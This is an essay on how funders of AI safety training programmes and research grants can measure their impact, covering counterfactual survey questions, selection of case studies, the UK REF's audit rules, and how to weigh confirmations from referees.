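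Claims about organisations vary in the same way. An alumnus told MATS that Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, would not exist without the programme, though another of Apollo's supporters could conceivably claim the same. Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus, a research group, said something like the group's agenda would probably have appeared anyway, but that MATS had brought it forward by more than a year. His answer is more modest and more useful because he describes what would have happened without MATS and estimates the delay.

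Respondents may also overlook alternatives that they never had to look for. Someone rejected by MATS could have applied elsewhere. Clay's dataset records 13 links between MATS and SPAR, another research programme, and seven between MATS and ARENA, a technical bootcamp. Each link apparently represents someone who attended both. One critical respondent to the 2024 survey wished they had waited a year before attending MATS because they had since improved their machine learning skills at ARENA.

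MATS also found that 30% of respondents, about 22 people, said they would have taken part without the stipend, which was $4,800 a month in the summer of 2023. I would not conclude from this alone that they would have entered alignment research without the programme, and that MATS may be mistaking a selection effect for its own result, because people may also offer to work unpaid when they see no other way in. The answers are better evidence about the stipend, which did not affect whether those 22 people came.

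Respondents know least about displacement, because an alumnus who gets a job seldom knows who came second. The 2025 survey offers an indirect clue in what alumni credited for MATS's effect on their careers: increased skill (32 mentions), a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and mentors' references (21). (MATS's summary says that connections and credentials dominate, which is true only if they are added together.) A newly skilled researcher may do work that nobody else would have done, whereas a better résumé may only move its owner ahead of an equally good candidate, although employers do gain if it helps them find good people faster. Displacement is more likely if candidates are plentiful, and one estimate is that between 2,000 and 2,500 fellows will finish AI safety research programmes in 2026.

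### An audit of 17 programmes

In 2026 an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety and had no stake in any of the programmes checked how 17 of them measured their own impact. The 17 included MATS, BlueDot Impact, ARENA, SPAR and a fellowship run by the AI company Anthropic. The specialist used AI to find the published claims, then checked each figure against the page it came from. By then, funders had put at least $70 million into such programmes.

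| What the programme had published | Programmes out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group of any kind | 0 |
| The response rate of the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| A fully loaded cost per outcome | 1 |
| Measures of success fixed before a cohort began | 0 |
| Caveats about method beside the headline figure | 2 |

A programme's *fully loaded* cost includes staff, premises and all other expenses, and the evaluator divides it by the number of outcomes rather than the number of participants. BlueDot Impact put the cost of its 2022 course at roughly £440 per student. If one student in 20 changed career, the cost would be £8,800 per career change. If half of those students would have changed career anyway, it would be £17,600 per change that the course caused. These shares are invented, but a funder needs estimates of both to compare a cheap online course with an expensive fellowship.

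The auditor found some of the strongest claims in advertisements and appeals. LASR Labs, a research programme, said in recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni had gone on to work in AI safety or security. The Talos Fellowship gave its figure of 70% in a donation appeal, but included the underlying numbers, 58 of 83 alumni. BlueDot, which had raised $35 million, claimed that 25% of its graduates found "impactful roles" within six months, but did not define such a role or say how many graduates it had counted. BlueDot had been much more open about its method in its 2022 analysis.

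Only AI Safety Camp, which forms teams of newcomers for a few weeks of research, had commissioned an outside assessment and published all of it. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* combined a survey with tracking of participants and estimated that 5–10% plausibly become AI safety researchers. This is far less flattering than the other figures, partly because the camp is a short, introductory programme. The assessment also cautions that participants who went on to do more in the field may not have needed the camp. Holton and Yagudin, who wrote it, disclose that it was not fully independent, since Yagudin and another director of the firm were alumni of the camp and the camp's organisers could comment on a draft.

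The auditor remarked that the programmes with the most money seemed to share the fewest details. A MATS staff member explained this differently, saying that AI Safety Camp had sought an outside assessment because it was struggling to raise money, while better-funded programmes had no such need. He added that Coefficient Giving, a large grant-maker, had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times without publishing the results. If so, the audit measured what programmes disclose, not everything their funders know. But unpublished analyses don't help smaller donors or applicants choosing between fellowships, and outsiders can't check whether the analyses avoid the errors above.

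### Speeding careers up

The same member of staff also questioned what the audit was looking for. He said MATS exists mainly to bring talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, not to be the only reason anyone gets hired. It deliberately chooses the strongest applicants, who would presumably go elsewhere if they had a better option, such as a full-time job at a safety organisation. On this view, asking people whether they would have entered the field "at all" misses most of what the programme does.

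If a fellowship brings a researcher into the field nine months early and she stays for ten years, an evaluator who credits the programme with all her work counts 120 months when it added only nine, overstating its effect about thirteenfold. But if only the next three years matter, because AI companies will settle on their methods by then, the fellowship raises her working time in that period from 27 months to 36, an increase of a third. The argument from acceleration is therefore much stronger for people who expect very powerful AI within a few years, as the MATS staff member does.

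Acceleration still depends on a counterfactual, though, because an evaluator can't say that someone arrived nine months early without knowing when she would have arrived otherwise. The point about the strongest applicants is also weaker than it looks. Their choice of MATS suggests it was their best option that season, but they are also the people most likely to have found a job by the next one. Their gain from the fellowship is how much better it was than their second-best option.

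The published evidence for acceleration is thin. In the 2024 survey, 10% of alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. These figures cover papers and posts, not careers, and leave out people who thought their publication would never have appeared without MATS. The auditor replied that speed is in some ways easier to test than whether someone entered the field at all, because the date of a person's first job is often public. The auditor proposed comparing fellows with rejected applicants.

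Others pointed out benefits that a placement rate misses, such as introducing future co-founders to each other or reaching people who had never considered AI safety. A survey that asked about these benefits would pick up some of them. The auditor acknowledged that staff at small programmes have little time for evaluation.

### Questions worth asking

One programme, ML4Good (2026), responded to the audit by publishing an impact assessment that it had previously used only in a funding application. ML4Good runs free residential bootcamps of about eight days for around 20 people at a time. By its own account, it gave a response rate, tried to estimate results for people who had not replied, calculated a fully loaded cost per outcome and stated its caveats. It had also fixed its measures before surveying its alumni, although not before the bootcamps. It had no comparison group but said it would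 aim to have one for its next cohort. ML4Good also asks applicants to commit to completing surveys after the bootcamp, which costs nothing and may raise the response rate.

Programmes could improve their questions just as easily by asking for a number instead of offering "possibly" and "probably", for example, "What is the chance, from 0 to 100%, that you would have published this without us?" If the answer is high, they could then ask how many months later the work would have appeared. MATS's longest option, "more than six months", covers both a seven-month delay and a three-year one, which is too coarse to test a claim about speed.

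The best time to ask about alternatives is just after the offer, when people still know what they are and no longer have an applicant's reason to deny having any. The programme can ask for the three most likely alternatives in order, with a rough chance for each. Suppose a new fellow says that without the place there would be a 60% chance of joining another fellowship, a 30% chance of staying in her present job and a 10% chance of doing research independently. Suppose also that people on those paths end up in AI safety 70%, 20% and 50% of the time. Her chance of entering the field anyway is then

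0.6 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.53,

so the programme can claim about 47% of the credit for her entering the field, before any allowance for displacement. The fellow supplies only the first number in each pair, which is the one that she knows something about. The others have to come from the records of people who actually took those paths.

The question about displacement should go to employers. Soon after hiring an alumnus, a manager usually remembers who else was on the shortlist and can say whether that person would have done the job equally well. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours came close to this when it noted 15 cases in which an employer had hired someone through its headhunting whom the employer had not otherwise been considering.

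Programmes should decide what counts as success before they see any results. In MATS's first survey, 78% of respondents were working on alignment, 49% as employees or interns and 29% as independent researchers. Either 78% or 49% could be the right measure, but a programme that chooses after seeing the results will be tempted to choose the larger. To avoid this, it can publish a dated note beforehand that defines the outcome, sets the date of measurement, and promises to count everyone who started, looking up those who don't reply.

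UK AISI could do some of this now. Its first 60 teams received their grants only this year, so most probably still remember where else they would have looked for money.

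## Case studies of funded programmes

Alumni can answer a survey without explaining how the programme changed anything. Evaluators who want that explanation write an *impact case study*, an account of how one funded project led to a change outside it. Each case study takes days or weeks, so evaluators can study only some of the projects, and their choice of projects often matters more than anything they do afterwards.

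### How evaluators make one

Suppose that in 2030 the official at UK AISI has the budget for ten case studies of the first 60 Alignment Project grants. She could choose them most quickly by asking colleagues for good examples. She would then interview the researchers, ask who has used their work, and interview those users.

The users of the research funded by the grant to Silverstein and Ganguli would be engineers at an AI company. If an evaluator asks an engineer "How did the Stanford research help you?", the engineer will probably find something kind to say. If the evaluator instead asks how the company chose its training method, the engineer may mention the research unprompted or name a different paper. The evaluator should also ask what the company would have used otherwise.

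Next she collects documents, preferably ones that people wrote at the time for their own purposes. An internal memo from 2028 that compares two optimisers is better evidence than praise from 2030, because nobody wrote it to please a funder. Last, she writes out the chain from research to use. For example, the grant paid for a test, an engineer read the results, and the company ran its own trial and then switched methods. She notes her evidence for each link, or that she has none. Referees can later confirm or correct the links, and process tracing can test the whole chain against rival explanations.

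Published case studies are often much shorter. The University of York's *Seeking safety in autonomous systems* has three headings, for the issue, the research and the outcome. A writer can fill in all three without mentioning what would have happened anyway.

### The largest collection

Britain's Research Excellence Framework (REF), the national assessment of university research, is the largest user of the method. Universities submitted 6,975 impact case studies in 2014 and 6,781 in 2021. Each 2021 case study had five parts.

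| Part | What the university had to provide |
|---|---|
| Summary of the impact | About 100 words |
| Underpinning research | An account of the work, which could date back to 2000, and who did it |
| References to the research | Up to six publications or other outputs |
| Details of the impact | How the research led to the change, who benefited and when |
| Sources to corroborate the impact | Up to ten documents or people that could confirm the claims |

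Departments have a lot at stake, because impact made up a quarter of their result in 2021, up from a fifth in 2014. They choose which cases to submit, and in 2021 a department with 30 researchers needed only three, so it could pick its best three from two decades of work. In 2014, assessors placed more than four-fifths of the impact they saw in their top two grades. One would expect this when departments submit selected successes, so the grades are weak evidence of what the average research project achieves.

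The REF's counterfactual rule requires a university to show that the impact would not have happened, or would have been much smaller, without the research. The university doesn't have to show that the research itself depended on the funding. A funder using the REF's template could therefore show that an AI company's new training method depended on the Stanford test without learning whether the test depended on the grant.

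Some researchers think that even the first of these questions is neglected. In Brookings' *(re)Searching for impact*, a development researcher complains about newsletters announcing that a randomised trial had "impact" because someone had begun to scale up the programme it tested. The researcher writes that people who insist on a control group in their research are "happy to jettison any counterfactual in search of demonstrable impact".

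The same author points out that good research often delays policy. A minister who has one study in favour of roads can start building. If she commissions more research, some of it may favour railways, which makes it harder to go ahead. That delay may be the most useful thing the research does, but it makes a poor case study because nothing was built. AI safety funders should expect this problem often, because a test that persuades a company not to release a model leaves no product to point to.

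Another of the author's examples supports the use of case studies, though the essay does not make that point. In the 1970s Armida Fernandez, a doctor at Sion hospital in Mumbai, halved deaths among newborn babies by moving a wash basin into the ward, replacing incubators whose warm water bred germs, and having staff rub the babies with oil to keep them warm. The author suspects that academic journals would prefer a clever study of financial incentives that cut deaths by 5%. An evaluator who interviewed the nurses would learn about Fernandez's work, which a citation count would miss.

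### Thirteen cases from York

The Assuring Autonomy International Programme ran at the University of York from 2018 to 2023. Its researchers worked on how to show that robots, self-driving vehicles and other autonomous systems are safe, which makes it one of the programmes most similar to today's AI safety funds to have gone through an impact review. The university and the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British charity, contributed £12m. The University of York's *The Assuring Autonomy International Programme* reports that this paid for 26 demonstrator projects, which tried out safety methods in settings such as hospitals, ships and mines. The team also published 169 peer-reviewed papers, trained more than 1,000 people and produced AMLAS, free guidance on building a *safety case* for a machine-learning component. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe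 enough for a particular use.

The review came out in December 2022. Lloyd's Register Foundation reports that independent evaluators did 13 case studies, interviewed team members, attended workshops and used survey data from the programme's community. Most of the training programmes in the 2026 audit had published far less external evaluation.

York's part in the review is less clear. The University of York's *AAIP Impact Report 2022* (2022) describes the review as a project that "we undertook". On another page, York calls the published document a "short review" based on the consultants' work. So it seems that consultants gathered the evidence and the people under review had at least some say in what was published. The review also set out a vision for the programme's next five years, when the grant had about a year left. The foundation later funded a successor, and Lloyd's Register Foundation's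 *Centre for Assuring Autonomy* puts the whole grant at £13.9m for 2017 to 2028.

In announcing the review, neither the foundation nor York explained how the 13 cases were chosen or mentioned what would have happened without the programme. The foundation wrote that the York team had become the "go-to-experts" in the safety of autonomous systems, which is a claim about peers, but it named none. York's website has almost the same sentence in the first person.

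York has also published profiles of people who used or supported the work, and most of them had close ties to the programme.

| User | What York reports | Tie to York or the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Lydia Gauerhof, research engineer at Bosch | Bosch shared AMLAS across its departments | Programme Fellow, co-author with York researchers, reviewer of the draft guidance |
| Nicholas Hall, inspector at the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator | He expected the research to feed into the regulator's work | Regulatory partner in a demonstrator project |
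| Shakir Laher, of NHS Digital, which ran technology for England's health service | Industry treats some York practices as the standard | Former York master's student |
| Engineers building satellites to detect wildfires | AMLAS helped them show that their models were safe | Apparently one of the programme's own demonstrator projects |

Laher's praise shows why an evaluator needs to check dates. In the University of York profile, his example of a York practice that industry has adopted is Goal Structuring Notation, a way of drawing safety arguments as diagrams. York researchers developed it in the 1990s, long before the programme began. The quotation is good evidence that York's safety research has been useful, but not that the £12m was useful.

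The ties don't mean that anyone was lying. Gauerhof was well placed to judge AMLAS because she had worked on it. But the University of York's *Industry and academia working together to make autonomous systems safer for all* shows that she had also written a paper with York researchers before she became a Fellow. Bosch might have kept learning from York without the programme, which would be a selection effect among companies.

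Interest in the subject was also growing elsewhere in those years. Governments were drafting AI laws, and companies that wanted to sell self-driving technology needed a way to argue that it was safe. Gauerhof recalls that there was no international standard for AI, and that she and a colleague saw the need for academia and industry to agree on an approach. If York had not written guidance, someone else might have, perhaps a year or two later. Thirteen case studies of York's partners can't show whether that would have happened, because the people who would know are at the universities, standards bodies and consultancies that were working on the same problem.

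Even so, the Bosch case contains useful evidence. After York published the guidance, Bosch held two workshops on it and then shared it between departments. Spending engineers' time this way is stronger evidence than praise. According to Gauerhof, Bosch's teams use the guidance to check their own arguments, and people who come from AI and know little about safety engineering find its structure clear.

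Gauerhof says that without shared guidance, a team would write its own safety case from scratch, and usually only its authors would understand it well. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, which is about evaluating AI tools and not research grants, advises evaluators to describe clearly whatever they are comparing an intervention with, including what "business as usual" involves. Gauerhof's description is a start, and an evaluator could follow it up by asking to see one of Bosch's older safety cases and finding out whether any team that missed the workshops now uses AMLAS.

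The Bosch case also suggests how the research reached the company. Gauerhof became a Fellow, wrote a paper with the York team, reviewed the draft guidance and then helped to bring it into Bosch. These ties make her testimony weaker evidence, but they may also be why the guidance was adopted. If so, a funder that wants companies to use its research should pay for people to work in both universities and companies. It should also expect little use among companies it has had no contact with, and it could test that by looking for a company that adopted AMLAS without knowing anyone at York.

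York researchers later reviewed the same projects together. In *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025) examined whether the teams behind 22 demonstrators (York counts 26 elsewhere) had studied the people and organisations around the machine. Only one had used a method to do so. That team, which was adapting an AI system for the Welsh ambulance service, had interviewed and observed staff to learn how the system would fit into their work. A driving project had called its own framework "human-centred" in its final report, but the reviewers disagreed. Each project could have supplied a flattering case study on its own, and the gap became visible only when the reviewers asked the same question about all of them.

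The successor centre has also published a review of all 26 projects, which together cost more than £5.5m. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy (CfAA) publishes Demonstrator Project Review*, the review showcases their "breadth, impact, and legacies". Because it covers every project, it can't include only the best ones, though its authors still decide what to write about each.

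### Three regrants that went well

Philanthropic funders also write case studies, usually with smaller budgets and more candour. Manifund, a platform for charitable funding, gives experts it calls regrantors between $50,000 and $400,000 each to spend on projects they believe in. *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, by Jesse Richardson, set out to discuss regrants he thought were great and others that fitted less well. Richardson had recently joined Manifund, described his views as "low-confidence hot takes", and invited readers to help fund the next round.

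| Regrant he admired | Money from regrantors | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Timaeus, research on how structure forms inside a model during training | $143,200 | Papers, a conference, talks at three AI companies, $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology | $37,000 | Growth from 26,000 to 51,000 subscribers and a team of six |
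| A 2024 guide to research in AI safety | $9,000 | Publication in December 2024, with about half the upvotes of the 2023 edition |

Richardson thinks that Timaeus would probably have found its later funding anyway, but credits Manifund with getting it started several months sooner and with more secure finances. Timaeus co-founder Jesse Hoogland agrees that the team started months earlier. He adds that a public grant let other funders see who was backing the work, and he is "pretty sure" that this helped him raise more.

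Hoogland had also told MATS that its fellowship brought his research agenda forward by more than a year. Both of his statements may be true, because without MATS there might have been nothing for Manifund to fund in 2023. Evan Hubinger, one of the four regrantors, had mentored him at MATS. But if MATS and Manifund each count Timaeus as a success, adding up their successes counts it twice, and the evidence for both claims comes largely from Hoogland.

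The evidence on ChinaTalk is more mixed. Richardson writes that it continued "on the strong trajectory it was on in late 2023", which suggests that it might have kept growing without the money. It had also covered DeepSeek before most of the Western press, so it was well placed when the Chinese AI company became famous in January 2025. The better argument for additionality comes from Joel Becker, one of the regrantors, who argued that philanthropists were scared of funding work on China, partly because they lacked expertise, and that advertisers could be nervous too. An evaluator can check for this gap in funding by asking other funders whether they had turned ChinaTalk down.

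The smallest grant may be the most informative, because it went least well. Gavin Leech, who wrote the funded work, had proposed a polished version for policymakers as part of his most expensive option. Open Philanthropy gave $5,000 but declined to fund the polished version, and nobody produced it. Neel Nanda, one of the two regrantors, was less convinced than Richardson that the grant had been especially good. Richardson says he would still have endorsed it had he known the result. He may be right, but he had not set a standard beforehand that the project could fail to meet.

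### A game that never appeared

In July 2022 the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes mostly small grants to reduce risks to humanity's future, gave Lone Pine Games $100,000 to develop and market a video game. The game was meant to explain the stop button problem, the difficulty of building an AI that will not resist being switched off. No game had appeared when a critic later publicly challenged the grant. The critic argued that Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, had already explained the problem well in 2017, and claimed to have found many other disappointing grants, some of them worse, to people who had published little or nothing.

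The fund manager who had led the grant accepted that it looked bad in retrospect. The fund had made it when money was plentiful and good projects were scarce, and the manager would probably not make it again. But the manager added that most early ventures fail, and that at market salaries $100,000 pays for only two to five months of a good software engineer's time.

The argument then moved to another game, *Universal Paperclips*, in which the player becomes an AI that turns everything into paperclips. It had more than 450,000 players in its first 11 days. One participant thought it was a good game that conveyed the ideas faithfully, but knew of nobody who had gone into AI safety because of it, and no policy or later work that built on it. Another knew several people who had come across safety ideas through the game, and guessed it had been worth more than $100,000. Someone else had played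 it several months before reading *Superintelligence*, the book that persuaded them to take AI risk seriously, and thought the game had made the book easier to understand.

The two sides may have been describing the same facts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one player in 50,000, or nine people in all, went into AI safety because of the game. If the field employs 3,000 people and an evaluator interviews 30 of them at random, she has about a 9% chance of meeting any of the nine. She would probably report that the game had no visible effect, though at $100,000 those nine careers would have cost about $11,000 each. A well-connected person who hears many such stories would remember one or two. One participant in the dispute made this point by comparing the game with advertising, which companies buy although few customers can name an advert that changed their mind. The sceptic replied, reasonably,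 that people do trace their careers to Miles's videos, although one of his popular introductions had drawn only about 150,000 views in two years. Comparing the game with the videos is more useful than either side's list of acquaintances, and a survey of people in the field could test the comparison with a single question.

Another participant distinguished games that change nobody's mind from games that never get made, two kinds of failure that the rest of the argument had mixed together. Nobody can predict whether a game will change anyone's mind, so a fund that takes risks should accept many games that don't. Whether a game gets made should be much less uncertain, and a funder can easily check whether the game exists for every grant it has made.

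### A sampling rule for a small funder

The York evaluators, Richardson and the fund's critic all presented individual cases, but none has shown how those cases relate to the rest of the grants. Cases a funder chooses for their success show what its money can do at best, and how. A critic who looks for failures can learn where projects break down, which is useful for improving the application process, but not how often they do. Only a random sample or a review of every grant can support a claim about the typical grant.

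A random sample has its own weakness. Say a funder has 40 finished grants, of which four achieved a great deal, 12 achieved something modest and 24 achieved nothing. If it draws six at random, there is about an even chance (51%) that it will miss all four of the best. Those four may account for nearly all the value of the programme. A funder that backs risky projects therefore needs both kinds of case, and needs to keep them apart. It could proceed like this:

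1. List every grant that ended at least two years ago, including the ones that stopped early and the ones it keeps private, and put a date on the list.
2. Before asking anyone for results, have the staff write down the four grants that they think achieved most. Study all four.
3. Draw six of the other 36 at random, by a method that outsiders can repeat. If a grantee refuses to take part, report the refusal and don't replace the case with an easier one.
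4. Send all 40 grantees a short form that quotes what they promised in their application and asks what now exists. Check a random fifth of the answers.
5. Ask the same questions in all ten case studies, including what the team and the users would have done otherwise, and publish all ten with a note of which were random.

Each of the six random cases stands for six grants, so if one turns out to have been useful, the best estimate is that six of the 36 were. This estimate is very rough, since anything from one to 21 useful grants would be consistent with that result at the usual 95% confidence level. The form is more precise because it covers every grant, but it only checks whether the promised work exists. A funder that cares more about where its money went than about the number of projects can give larger grants a higher chance of selection, provided it adjusts the estimate to account for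 this.

Participants in the dispute about the game proposed spending between 2% and 8% of a fund's money on evaluation. The Long-Term Future Fund's average grant is about $40,000, so 40 grants would total about $1.6m, and 2% of that is about $32,000. Processing 40 forms at two hours each and writing ten case studies at 25 hours each would take 330 hours, which the budget would cover at a little under $100 an hour. An outside evaluator would be better than a member of staff, although the fund has commissioned some retrospective work and was unhappy with the results.

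If the forms show that a promised product does not exist, the funder should add that grant as an eleventh case and study why. The fund paid for the video game without tying any of the money to intermediate results. One of its managers said the fund would probably set such conditions for a similar grant now, but that agreeing on them could easily double the time needed to assess an application.

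## Checking claims with referees

A case study of the grant to Silverstein and Ganguli would depend on what people told the evaluator. If it includes a claim that an engineer read the test results before her company chose a training method, someone outside the research team should be able to confirm or deny it. The evaluator asks the grantee to name people or documents that can support the claim, then contacts the people and reads the documents. These people, called *referees*, confirm, correct or deny facts. They don't need to judge the quality of the research, which is the job of expert reviewers.

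### How the Research Excellence Framework checks claims

Britain's REF modelled its case studies on an Australian pilot. According to Penfield and colleagues, researchers in the pilot submitted evidence of their impact and an expert panel verified it. Australia dropped the plan after a change of government in 2007.

Under the REF 2021 rules, universities had to support each case study with outside sources and state which claim each source supported. A source could be a public document, a confidential report, a statement already written by a user of the research, or a person whom the REF team could contact. A university could name at most five such people per case. Fast Track Impact (2019), a company that trains researchers, quotes the REF team's explanation that it did not expect to contact more than five. Under the guidance for the next assessment (REF 2029, 2025), the limit remains five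 and one testimonial per organisation should be enough.

Panels graded each case on its narrative and could turn to the sources only in an audit. REF 2021's *Index of revisions to the ‘Audit Guidance’ (2019/04)* (2020) describes the process. The REF team first chose cases that worried the panels, then added others at random to spread the audit across universities and subjects. The team could read the documents or contact the named people. If the evidence did not support a claim, the panel ignored that claim and judged the rest of the case. If the team could not verify that a case was eligible, the case received the lowest grade.

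REF 2021's *Research Excellence Framework 2021* (2023), the director's report on the exercise, gives the results. The random audit covered 213 case studies at 111 universities, about 3% of the total. In four of them, something remained unverified or needed correcting. Panels raised another 172 queries about impact, which led to 65 adjustments, but these mostly added evidence files that the universities had not sent. (The pandemic had made it optional to send evidence in advance, and about 85% of case studies came with it anyway.)

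A failure rate of about 2% suggests that universities kept good records. It is much weaker evidence that the claims were fair, because the universities chose the sources themselves. The director's account of the audit doesn't mention how many referees anyone spoke to. REF 2021 also advised people writing testimonials to discuss the researchers' contribution and its impact with the researchers first, and to send them the finished testimonial. Few referees who follow this advice would contradict an inflated claim, because they hear the claim from the researchers and send their answer back to them.

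Universities had good reason to inflate their impact claims. *Towards a cartography of impact* (Watermeyer, 2016) reports a calculation that a successful impact submission to the 2014 exercise could be worth some £375,000, and that some universities hired copywriters to help. In 32 interviews, panel members described difficulty interpreting the supporting evidence and seeing past the way researchers "sold" their stories. An audit may not solve this. Simon Green of the University of Salford, who sat on a pilot panel for 2029, says in Times Higher Education's *Fears over ‘polishing’ of REF statements spark audit calls* that misrepresentation will be hard to prove unless the auditors find a very technical breach. He was talking about universities' descriptions of their research culture, but an impact narrative leaves as much room for a favourable gloss.

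### Checking one claim

A funder with 60 grants can be more thorough. Suppose Stanford writes in its final report, "Our test led the company to adopt a new training method in 2029, which made its models safer." No single person knows whether all of that is true, so the UK AISI official first splits it into statements that individual people could confirm from their own knowledge.

| Statement | Who would know |
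|---|---|
| The team published its test before the company chose its method | Anyone who looks up the date |
| The company's engineers read the results before choosing | Those engineers |
| The company now trains its models this way | Its training staff |
| Without the test, the company would have kept its old method or switched later | The people who made the decision, in part |
| The new method made the models safer | No referee; expert reviewers would have to judge |

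The second and third statements are about use, and the fourth is about the counterfactual. *Evaluating impact from research* (Reed, Ferré and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes research that was *necessary* for an impact, which could not have happened without it, from research that was *sufficient* to cause the impact alone. An engineer's confirmation that she used the results establishes neither. The official therefore asks about the fourth statement separately, and never reports a yes to "Did you use it?" as an answer to "Would you have done this anyway?" Even a decision-maker can only estimate the answer to the second question. A question from the REF's advice on testimonials helps: was the research the main piece of evidence, or one of many?

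Next she draws up a list of referees. The grantee names three people and explains how each of them knows the facts. The official then finds at least three more by role, such as whoever ran the training team in 2028 or argued for a rival method. She can also ask each referee who else took part in the decision. She notes any ties each person has to the research team. The REF did something similar in 2021. According to Fast Track Impact's *Everything you need to know about the final REF2021 guidance on impact*, universities had to say whether a person giving a testimonial had helped to deliver the impact or was only reporting on it.

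The evaluator should write to the referees herself. The University of Exeter warned its partners that the REF team might contact them directly or through the university. Going through a university is convenient, but the researchers then learn whom she is asking, and a referee who expects to work with them again may answer more kindly.

In each conversation, the official first asks the open questions of a case-study interview without mentioning the claim. She then reads out the claim and asks what is wrong with it. If the referee brings up the Stanford test before hearing the claim, that is strong evidence for it, since few people would name a study that had played no part. If he doesn't, that is weaker evidence against the claim, because people often forget where an idea came from.

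Afterwards the official records whether the referee confirmed each statement, corrected it, denied it, did not know, declined to answer or never replied, and she publishes the number of each result. A correction can be the most useful result. If an engineer says that the company had begun its own trial before the Stanford paper appeared, the test can't have prompted the trial, though it may have helped the company finish sooner. The official should print the original and corrected claims side by side, but first give the researchers a chance to reply, because referees can make mistakes.

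She can't check every sentence in 60 reports with referees. Reed and colleagues note that risky or controversial claims usually call for a higher standard of proof, so she might start with the claims that the funder is about to base a large new grant on.

### What a second referee adds

The number of referees an evaluator needs depends on how those referees learned the facts. Suppose she starts with even odds that a statement is true, and that a referee would confirm a true statement 60% of the time and a false one 20% of the time, out of loyalty or poor memory. A confirmation is then three times as likely if the statement is true, so it raises the odds to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. A confirmation from a second referee with separate knowledge triples the odds again, to 9 to 1, or 90%.

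If the second referee knows only what the first has told him, he will agree with her whether she is right or wrong, so his answer leaves the probability at 75%. In practice the official may suspect a shared source without being sure. If there is an even chance that the second referee is repeating the first, he would back her up 80% of the time when the statement is true and 60% of the time when it is false, so his confirmation multiplies the odds by only 4/3.

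A missing reply is also evidence, because a referee may find it awkward to contradict a colleague. If referees ignore the official 30% of the time when the statement is true and 50% of the time when it is false, each missing reply multiplies the odds that the statement is true by 0.6.

| What the official hears | Odds | Probability that the statement is true |
|---|---|---|
| One referee confirms | 3 to 1 | 75% |
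| Two independent referees confirm | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| Two confirm, but the second relies on the first | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| Two confirm, with an even chance that the second relies on the first | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Two independent referees confirm and four others never reply | 1.2 to 1 | 54% |

In the last case, the official could truthfully write that every referee who replied had confirmed the statement. Her readers would then believe the statement far more than they should, so she also needs to publish when referees refuse or don't reply.

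The quality of the referees matters as much as their number. If a friend of the team would confirm 95% of true statements and 85% of false ones, their confirmation raises the probability of a claim from 50% to only 53%. Ten such friends, each with separate knowledge, would all have to confirm the claim to reach the 75% that a single, more discerning referee provides.

An evaluator can find out whether referees share a source by asking each one, "Did you see this yourself, or did someone tell you?" and tracing the answers back. Most of the partners York quoted on its Assuring Autonomy programme had worked or studied with its researchers, so their accounts might have had a common origin. The REF's advice to talk to the researchers first risks giving every referee the same account.

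### How a small field runs out

Independent referees are hard to find in a young field. In a hypothetical specialty of 200 people, for example, one funder might support 60% of those outside the team's circle.

| People whom the evaluator removes | Number removed | Number left |
|---|---|---|
| Co-authors of the team | 25 | 175 |
| Other colleagues, past and present | 20 | 155 |
| Others whom the same funder pays | 93 | 62 |
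| Competitors for the same grants or with rival methods | 31 | 31 |

Perhaps three of the remaining 31 are in a position to know whether a particular company used the research, and one of those three will probably not reply.

The number of people left who know the facts depends most on the funder's share of the field. If the funder paid 10% of the 155, the same steps would leave about seven, and if it paid 90%, they would leave fewer than one. For the Alignment Project, "the same funder" could mean any of sixteen backers.

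Removing competitors may be a mistake. A rival has little to gain by confirming someone else's success, so the official should pay attention if he does. Suppose he would confirm a true claim 40% of the time and a false one 5% of the time. His confirmation would multiply the odds that the claim is true by eight, raising the probability from 50% to 89%, almost as much as two ordinary referees would. His denial would be much weaker evidence. Keeping the competitors in this example doubles the pool from 31 to 62, though the official has to weigh a rival's yes and no differently.

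### Looking outside the field

Users in industry or government are the obvious people to ask because they know first-hand what they used. But they may know little about the alternatives, and the person who made the decision in 2028 may have left by 2030. They may also not be independent. Several AI companies back the Alignment Project, so an engineer at one of them could be praising a grant that her employer helped fund.

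Specialists in other countries are less likely to share an employer with the team or attend the same conferences, but they are also less likely to know what happened inside a British regulator or a Californian company. The Alignment Project has applicants and backers abroad, so the official would still have to check each person's ties. Translation adds to the cost. REF 2029 accepts existing documents in any language, but only contacts who can communicate in English.

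Documents can replace referees for some claims. Sheffield Hallam University's *Examples of corroborating sources* lists some that universities used in high-scoring cases in 2014, including references to research in Department of Health guidance and in European Medicines Agency guidelines. Nobody can revise such a document as a favour. It proves that an official cited the research, but is only weak evidence that the research changed the official's mind. Internal memos might settle that question, but organisations usually don't release them.

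Another remedy is to promise referees confidentiality, which should make them franker. The REF publishes a referee's organisation and sometimes their position, but not their name. In a field of 200 people, describing someone as a training engineer at a named company may be enough to identify them, so the official may have to leave out the company as well. But readers can't check an anonymous answer and the researchers can't easily rebut it, so a hostile rival could discredit a claim with little risk. Having a second evaluator read the full notes would offer some protection.

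### Referees who are not free to answer

Some of the best-placed referees work for AI companies that treat their training methods as trade secrets. An engineer may be willing to help but allowed to say only that her company "follows the literature closely". If she declines because her employer forbids all such answers, she would have declined whether the claim was true or false. Unlike silence from someone free to reply, her refusal is not evidence either way, so the official should record it as a separate kind of refusal.

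The REF accepts confidential case studies if the organisation concerned has given permission. Panel members sign confidentiality agreements, and universities can ask the REF not to show a case study to members with a conflict of interest, or not to publish it. Because the organisation must give permission, a company could allow a case study about a method it adopted and block one about a method that failed.

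Work for security bodies is also hard to check. A university must ask the REF director in advance about a classified case, and the REF accepts it only if it can find assessors with security clearance, the right expertise and no direct conflict of interest, who also carry out any audit. The REF can search the whole of British research for these assessors, but a funder of AI safety would have only the 31 people left in the example, most of whom would have no clearance.

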